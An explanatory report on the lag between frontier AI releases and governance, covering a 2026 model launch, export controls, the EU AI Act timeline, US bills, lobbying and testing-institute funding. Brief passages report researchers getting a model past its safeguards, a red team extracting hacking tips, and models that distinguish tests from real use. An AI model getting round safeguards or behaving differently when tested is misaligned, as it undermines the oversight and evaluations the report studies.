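# Why governance of frontier AI lags behind product releases, and how trust between the parties could narrow the gap

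## The parties, their instruments and what trust means here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products that companies build on them. These models are very large neural networks that can write software, analyse documents, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few companies can afford to train one; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

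The governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, technical standards, outside tests and public promises that constrain how developers build and release their models. A developer releases a new model every few months, whereas a legislature or standards committee usually takes years to act. The governance lag is the time between a change in what AI systems can do, or in how people use them, and an enforceable or otherwise effective response. Its length depends partly on trust, because almost everyone who might respond has to rely on what developers disclose.

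### One release, from training to updates

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software.

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually at release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company trained the model on a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. It then trained the model further to become an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written values. During training, engineers saved snapshots of the model and tested several.

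Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and compared the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but Anthropic counted this as the strongest sign from any single test that the model might replace the rare expertise needed for novel biological weapons. It still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than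 with previous models".

Anthropic made that judgment itself. Its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were among the outside testers given access before release. Anthropic took their results into account, but the launch was still its decision.

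The system card is more than 300 pages long and is dated the day of the launch. Two days later, Anthropic rewrote the description of one safeguard because it had changed how the safeguard worked. On 25 June, it corrected the level of one risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

By then neither model was available. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check nationality, switched them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. The government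 lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September, with a *System Card* (2026), and version 5.2 on 9 November. An outside group that took three months to study Fable 5 would have published its findings after Anthropic had released its successor.

### What each party knows and controls

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
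| Developers | Training data, internal test results, how their own staff use the model | Release dates, safeguards, what to publish |
| Firms that deploy models | What their customers do with the product and where it fails | Which model they buy, and the limits they set in their own products |
| Legislatures | What witnesses, officials and public documents tell them | Statutes, budgets, the powers of regulators |
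| Regulators | What the law entitles them to demand | Rules, orders and penalties within their mandate |
| Government testing institutes | Results of their own tests, sometimes from before release | Their findings, but seldom the release itself |
| Auditors and private evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Their verdict, within the terms of access |
| Standards bodies | The practice of the members who send experts | The text of standards |
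| Civil society groups | Public documents, leaks, their own tests of public products | Publicity, lawsuits, pressure on lawmakers |
| Users | How the product behaves for them | Whether to use it, and what they report |

The parties with the most information rarely have the power to compel anyone. In June the government could shut down a product within hours, but its evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a company that also sells access to Claude. Anthropic was able to put that evidence in context. It reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that result. It also said that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong, but this too is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

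### Instruments, from statute to promise

A statute binds everyone it covers, and only a legislature can change it. Regulations fill in the detail. An agency can rewrite them without a new statute, but in the United States it normally has to publish a draft and take comments, and it often has to defend the result in court. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes a chapter on a quicker route, the "direct final" rule, which an agency adopts shortly after announcing it. A single adverse comment forces the agency to withdraw the rule, so the method suits corrections of wording far better than anything a large company might oppose.

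An order under an existing power can be much faster than either: the June directive arrived three days after the launch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government could move quickly because the power already existed, but for the same reason the power was a poor fit. Export controls distinguish people by nationality, while the worry was about what the model would do for anyone who got round its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

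Committees of experts write technical standards and revise them by consensus, which is slow. Most standards are voluntary, but some acquire legal weight. For example, once a European harmonised standard is officially listed, those who follow it are legally presumed to comply.

Soft law covers codes, commitments and guidelines that set expectations but that no government can directly enforce. The parties to such a text can amend it as soon as they agree. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised designated government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks" (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). Experience in other fields suggests that such measures may have only modest effects. Brian Rappert, who studied codes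 of conduct for the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, found that the codes mostly described existing practice. Rappert saw more value in the drafting, which got people talking about risks they had not considered.

A company's own policy is the easiest instrument to change, since the company can do it alone. For Mythos 5, Anthropic applied a different autonomy threshold from the one in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls the new threshold similar in spirit and a better match for the danger. That may well be right, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless, but the company is still setting its own constraints. Apart from executive orders, developers tend to have more say over the instruments that can be changed more quickly.

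### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Concern that law moves too slowly for technology is older than frontier AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the pacing problem its name. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes technology that keeps accelerating while the legal mechanisms that might oversee it are, "if anything, slowing down", with legislatures deadlocked, regulation ossifying and courts slow. As a result, according to Marchant, obsolete rules govern some problems and others have no meaningful oversight.

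One of Marchant's examples concerns air pollution. The US Congress wrote deadlines for cleaner air into a statute and tied them to a particular ozone standard, but the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, the deadlines made no sense. The problem came from how Congress wrote the statute, not from an unexpected invention.

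This does not mean that the law should always move sooner. But Andrew Askland argues in the introduction to the same volume that lawmakers cannot safely wait until a technology nears the market. By then, other systems may have grown up around the technology and locked it in, so that even an obviously better design comes too late.

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, set out both sides of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016), and once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and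 build it into economic and social life. Policymakers now face a version of this called the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks locking in bad rules and waiting risks acting too late.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* argues that scholars cite Collingridge more than they engage with his argument. They most often leave out his remedy. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to prefer choices they could still correct easily after a mistake. Frontier models vary a good deal in how easily they can be corrected. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers that it or its partners control, so it could switch the model off in an evening and return it with a new filter in under three weeks. Nobody can do that with a model whose files the public has already downloaded. Even for Fable 5, the obstacle was as much commercial as technical, since Anthropic objected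 to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over what it considered a minor flaw.

### Trust, trustworthiness and claims that outsiders can check

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, thinks that the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. A party is trustworthy in a given matter if it is competent, honest and reliable in it. Trust is an attitude, which people can hold towards a party that does not deserve it. She therefore thinks that more trust is the wrong aim, although people who worry about the lag often conclude that companies, governments and the public need to trust one another more.

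Trust depends on the matter in question. A regulator might reasonably rely on a developer's security team to patch a flaw but not on the same company's estimate of how dangerous its next model is. A company's reliability can also differ from the trust others place in it. A polished safety campaign can raise trust without making the company any more reliable, and a careful company can fail to convince anyone.

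It takes evidence to tell which case applies, and O'Neill warns in the essay *A Point of View* that the untrustworthy have every reason to tamper with it. They will hold it back, or "smother it in glossy publicity". The amount a party discloses is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. O'Neill wants the people who must decide to be able to follow the evidence, and by that standard a 300-page system card serves specialists much better than the public.

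Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, applied this to individual statements. By 2020 dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but nothing bound them to these principles, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. Brundage and colleagues point out that air passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. They argue that AI developers should therefore make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to turn out false and which outsiders can check against evidence. A promise to follow a specified protocol for handling data qualifies, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague for anyone to show that the company has broken it.

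Competition is another reason, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a motive to do the same. Claims that rivals can check weaken that motive. Brundage and colleagues want calibration, meaning confidence in proportion to the evidence, and they accept that the evidence will often fall short of proof.

Their proposal has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Some important claims cannot be verified, and verification does not replace governments that can change a company's incentives. They also call an actor "trustworthy" if it routinely supplies enough evidence for its claims, which is a narrower sense than O'Neill's. A company could meet that definition by proving many minor claims while staying vague about the most important one.

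The Fable 5 launch included claims that outsiders can test and claims they have to take on trust. Anthropic announced that when a filter flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anyone with an account can send a chemistry question and look for the notice. This check is imperfect because a silent switch would be hard to spot, but one well-documented case would refute the claim. Anthropic also said that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and outsiders have only its word for that figure.

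Users cannot test a more important claim in the system card, because they would need Anthropic's internal records to check it. Anthropic wrote that it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that was attributable to AI. Such a doubling would be a warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development, perhaps faster than anyone could oversee it.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, which said the company had plausibly passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been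 low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

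## Measuring the lag

To tell whether the governance lag is growing or shrinking, someone has to decide when it starts and ends. Both choices are debatable, and they can change the measured lag by years.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the lag into parts that an observer can time separately. Liu writes about robots in factories and warehouses, and asks how long their effects take to become reliably visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the workers and regions that lose out. Compensation of that kind has no close counterpart for most risks from frontier models, where the delay after a decision is mainly the wait until a new rule applies. With that substitution, the lag is the sum of three periods:

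- Noticing runs from a change in what models can do, or in how people use them, until a body with the power to act has reliable evidence of it.
- Deciding runs from then until that body adopts a rule or issues an order.
- Bringing into force runs from adoption until an authority can penalise those who ignore the rule.

Liu also proposes a rule for deciding when the lag ends. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers funding or other material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The rule is a little lenient about reviews, which can run for years without leading to any action. For frontier AI, it makes more sense to treat the opening of a review as the end of noticing and to keep counting the lag after that.

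Voluntary measures are harder to classify, but one can end the lag for a particular problem if it changes the product and outsiders can confirm that it works. The new filter changed the product without any statute requiring it. Anthropic's promise of closer cooperation with the government, made when Fable 5 returned, left the product as it was, so it did not end the lag.

### How long it takes to notice

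Officials who wait for published research on a model often wait months after its release. For *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated the age of the newest model in each of 40 studies when the study came out, between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the studies, at least one model family already had a public successor, and only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

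Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety, so the figures do not describe the whole field. Old evidence can still be good. Iacono points out that a finding about students' trust in a chatbot may hold for years, whereas a ranking of the best models can be wrong after one release.

Noticing can also be much quicker. The US government learned of Amazon's findings about Fable 5 within three days of the launch. OpenAI noticed a possible risk from GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its frontier safety framework.

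Outsiders cannot accurately measure the lag in a case like this. They can look up when OpenAI released Astra, but only OpenAI knows when its staff first suspected what the model could do, or how long they had been using it before the release. A lag measured from the release date leaves out that period, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of how long it was.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The finished Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, 1,178 days after the proposal.

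Most of the Act did not yet bind anyone. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's provision on dates, shows that the article on fines for these companies did not apply until the general start date, 2 August 2026.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, take effect even later. Under the original text, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because technical standards were late.

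The official text of this amendment records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The research service's timeline says the EU adopted it on 29 May, which is probably a mistake, since reports from the time support the official text. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announces the final vote in June (423 to 57, with 174 abstentions), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's approval on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have started to apply.

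The period from the first proposal to 2 August 2028 is 2,660 days, or a little over seven years and three months. Of those days, 1,482 fall after the Act's publication, so a faster legislature could have removed less than half of the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

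For frontier models, however, the relevant dates are those in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, not 2028. The lag should be counted from when those models became a mass product. If that was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, their developers first had duties under the Act after 976 days, and the Commission could first fine them after 1,341 days.

### US federal delays

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents about AI. It reports that several took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and gives three examples, which took 435, 445 and 664 days. These figures are not a range or an average for all 684 documents.

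None of the three has much to do with frontier models. The provision that took 664 days concerns a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service. The others deal with AI training for government procurement staff and with efforts against human trafficking. The figures also cover only the time Congress and the president took to decide, not the time it took anyone to notice the problem or the time from enactment to any effect.

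Any figure of this kind also understates the lag. A bill that Congress never passes has the longest delay of all, but it is left out of the calculation because it has no date of enactment. A sound average would count each unfinished bill as having taken "at least" the number of days it has waited so far.

### Release intervals and the ratio

Hung and colleagues contrast these delays with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Other developers release models at a similar pace. The dates below come from Iacono, Axios and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and include the Fable dates given earlier.

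| Developer | Model | Release or announcement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Preview | 24 April |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 16 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September |
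| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November |

Anthropic's Fable releases came 84 and 69 days apart, an average of about 77. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6. The interval is even shorter for a regulator, who has to watch all the developers at once. From 24 April to 16 July, these companies launched something about every two weeks, and the list is not complete.

Dividing the time it takes to make a rule by the time between releases gives the number of releases that occur while one rule is being made. The next table uses a round figure of 100 days between releases.

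| Rule | Period measured | Days | Releases per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to publication | 1,178 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to the last high-risk rules | 2,660 | 27 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release to first duties | 976 | 10 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release to first possible fines | 1,341 | 13 |
| 2026 amendment to the AI Act | Proposal to publication | about 250 | 2.5 |
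| Three US federal provisions | Proposal to enactment | 435 to 664 | 4 to 7 |
| US export directive on Fable 5 | Model's release to order | 3 | 0.03 |

Some rows start from a proposal and leave out the time it took to notice the problem, which makes legislators look faster than they were. The choice of release interval matters even more. The full AI Act spans about 35 releases at the Fable average of 77 days, and about 190 at one launch every two weeks. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing rules using the same release interval, or for following one kind of rule over time, but a single figure means very little without its interval.

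Progress can also be measured by the time between advances on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, rather than by counting version numbers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at about 3.4 months for eight leading developers. That is close to 100 days, so the round figure is not far from the pace of measurable progress.

### Coverage

A measure of the lag needs to include coverage, the share of the relevant activity that a rule reaches, as well as the number of days, because a quick rule can still miss most of the problem. Liu points out that institutions may respond promptly to the deployments they can see while most deployments go unreported.

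The June directive was quick but applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had also produced a demonstration of an attack on one vulnerability, and Anthropic names eight other models that could do the same. By the company's count, the order covered two of at least ten models with this ability.

A rule's coverage can also shrink while its text stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model's results by having it use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be able to do things that the drafters expected only from models above it.

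Hung and colleagues measure something related, which they call breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those that describe detailed measures against it. Of the 684 documents, 123 mention dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and 40 of those describe detailed measures. Nine mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and one of those describes detailed measures.

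These figures show what federal officials and legislators write about, not what the law covers. The documents include bills that never passed, and a minor section of a bill counts as much as a major executive order. Another limitation is that a language model did the classification. The counts are best used to find subjects that seem neglected, which then need to be checked against the law as a whole.

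### Whether the lag is overstated

That check matters because much of the law that applies to AI never mentions it. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not someone uses a language model to commit it. Hung and colleagues leave out most of these general laws, and they accept that such laws may already address some of the gaps they find, especially in finance and health care, which are heavily regulated. Liu also warns that governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum". Where an existing law forbids the harm, the lag is only the time it takes to notice a violation and enforce the law. The long delays in the table apply to matters that no existing law addresses well, such as a model that speeds up the development of its successors.

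Counting releases can also exaggerate the lag, because most new versions bring no new kind of danger and a well-drafted rule does not need to change with each one. But it can understate the lag when a small change in the version number hides a large change in ability. Iacono cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 by 15.1 percentage points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Abilities also change between releases, when a developer gives a model new tools or more time to reason.

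It might be better to count only the releases that cross a danger threshold. These are much rarer than releases overall, so the ratio would fall sharply. Astra, for example, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its critical level for cybersecurity. But the companies define these thresholds and judge when a model has crossed them, so the count would be harder to verify than release dates, which anyone can check.

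The most serious objection is that speed is a poor goal. The export directive has by far the best ratio in the table, but Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it would have shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government began to relax it within two weeks. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act was quick by EU standards, but it mainly made the lag longer, delaying the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

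The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, 131 days after publication. One statute can contain both very slow and fairly quick rules, so it makes more sense to measure the lag for each rule than for a whole law or legislature.

### Indicators of a narrowing lag

*The Moral Check* (2026) lists measures that organisations already use to monitor AI, among them the mean time to detect a problem, the mean time to respond, and whether audit reports arrive on time. It rates the evidence behind the measures of paperwork as strong on process and weak on outcomes, because nobody has linked complete paperwork to less harm. It is more informative to follow particular problems from the first sign to a change in practice. Several figures would then show whether the lag is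 narrowing:

- The number of days between a model's release and the first independent findings about it that reach a body able to act. If this fell below one release interval, officials would at least be reading about the current model. The preprints in Iacono's sample meet that standard, with a median of 56 days, but the journal articles are far from it.
- The number of days from reliable evidence to a binding decision, with unfinished cases included at their current length.
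- The number of days from a decision to the first possible penalty, and how often legislators postpone that date.
- The share of frontier models on the market that a given rule reaches, and the share that outsiders tested before release.
- The time it takes to correct a faulty rule. The government lifted the June directive after 18 days.

The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 reports in two large databases for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The rise could reflect more harm, wider use or better reporting, and better reporting would mean that people had become better at noticing incidents. The delay between an incident and its report is a clearer sign. The same index found that the share of businesses without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. That is a real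 change, but neither a written policy nor a public statement ends the lag.

Any of these figures could become a target. Dave and colleagues describe how benchmark scores stop measuring what they should once developers optimise for them, and Liu expects companies to game reported indicators and recommends third-party checks. A legislature could shorten its decision time by passing empty rules, and a company could make its response look faster by recording that it first noticed a problem later than it did. Outsiders can detect an empty rule by reading it, but they would need access to the company's internal records to detect a false date.

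## Finding the causes of the lag

At least eight causes lengthen the governance lag, and they don't all act at the same stage. Developers' secrecy mainly delays noticing a problem, while lobbying mainly delays the decision about it. Some causes also reinforce one another. For example, a testing institute with few staff learns little from developers, and a legislature with little evidence is easier to lobby.

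### Developers know more than regulators

Most of the information a regulator would need starts out inside the companies. Outsiders cannot reconstruct it by training a leading model themselves, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companies also use internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, so a dangerous ability can exist for some time before any official could see it.

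According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This overstates the case, because the UK AI Security Institute also tests some models. But the institute has no regulatory powers, so its access depends on the developers' consent.

More disclosure would fill only part of the gap, because developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's red team, whose members simulate attacks, needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips. OpenAI could not have disclosed any weakness its own testers had missed. In such cases, regulators need access and skilled testers more than documents.

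### The evidence dilemma

In the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, general-purpose AI changes quickly but evidence about new risks, and about what reduces them, emerges slowly, so officials have to act on weak evidence or wait. People could come to harm during the wait even if a late correction were easy, so this dilemma, unlike the Collingridge dilemma, does not depend on the technology becoming harder to change.

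Evidence comes slowly partly because tests before release poorly predict behaviour afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. A regulator who relied on the scores would have seen no reason to act. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

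When legislators start early, their draft may not fit the technology that follows, as happened in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes. Legislators then had to fit models such as GPT-4 into that structure, and they were still arguing over this in the final weeks of negotiation.

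There is also little agreement on remedies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals, one each from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, academic researchers, the California legislature and members of Congress. Most depended on skilled people and sound risk-management procedures, but there was no consensus on which techniques work best. An official convinced of the danger may therefore still not know what to require.

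However, governments can usually act without adopting a full set of rules. Narayanan and colleagues recommend investing first in whatever most proposals need, such as trained staff, because this keeps later options open. Governments can also adopt rules mainly to produce evidence, and Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to do so. The dilemma is a weak reason to postpone measures like these, and opponents of any rule can abuse it by always asking for more evidence.

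### Many chances to block a bill

In the US Congress, a bill normally has to get through committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then be signed by the president. The Senate also usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can vote on the bill. Opponents can stop the bill at any of these steps. If a bill faces six such steps and has an 80% chance of passing each, independently of the others, its chance of passing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

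The most prominent federal bill on frontier models is an example of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that on 23 July the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. By late November the sponsors were still revising the text. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors may have to start again.

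The number of hurdles cannot be the whole explanation. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the safety of frontier models, although each state has two legislative chambers and a governor with a veto. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three. The 80% in the calculation is not fixed, and the hurdles are not independent. When the people who can block a bill agree, it may pass every stage quickly.

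### Shortage of staff and money

The US testing centre, CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a good example of what a lack of resources does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work the government has assigned it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios probably differ because they use different figures for the American budget. If so, both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million,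 which is about what the Institute for Progress thinks the American centre needs.

Transformer also notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This suggests that the American centre found fewer, but developers decide what goes into these documents, and the centre may have passed on findings in private.

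Money would not solve all of the centre's problems, because several don't obviously result from its small budget. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, that the next director resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues more broadly against blaming a lack of capacity. An American agency that proposes a rule must consider public comments, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant one. Large firms can exploit this by submitting more technical material than others can afford to keep up with, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Comments can also be fake. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated,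 and language models have since made plausible comments almost free to produce. In Broughel's view, an agency with better tools but the same incentives will make the same decisions and produce better-looking justifications for them.

Broughel's evidence is mixed, because he also cites a government survey in which almost all of 52 offices said that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. His argument also applies better to rule-writing agencies than to a testing centre, whose output depends more directly on how many skilled people it employs. The British institute, by contrast, finds flaws quickly but cannot order anyone to fix them.

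### Lobbying

Companies can delay a rule by persuading legislators to oppose it, or by making support for it politically dangerous. In the United States, much of the money for this goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

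They fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who also lost.

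It is therefore doubtful how much influence the money bought. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The critics he quotes think the industry underestimated public hostility to data centres and automation. The money also went to both sides of the argument, so not all of it supported delay.

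Election results are an incomplete test of lobbying, however, because they don't show which bills legislators decided not to write. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against the co-author of a safety law might decide not to write one. Companies can also gain influence without giving to campaigns. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan describes firms that grow quickly where the law is unclear and then rely on their users to resist restrictions, a strategy he associates with Uber and calls "too big to ban". Anthropic objected to the recall of Fable 5 on similar grounds, but this did not stop the government.

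### Federal and state governments in conflict

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which is known as pre-emption. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so much of the dispute concerns whether the rest of the federal government can displace state laws without one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the main steps:

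- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous".
- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 14 May the governor of Colorado signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, which xAI and the Justice Department had challenged in court. No court had yet ruled.
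- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement. It argues that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. EPIC may well be right, but the Colorado case suggests that a legal threat can work without a ruling. EPIC says the new version of the Colorado law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The order of events does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but they very likely contributed to it.

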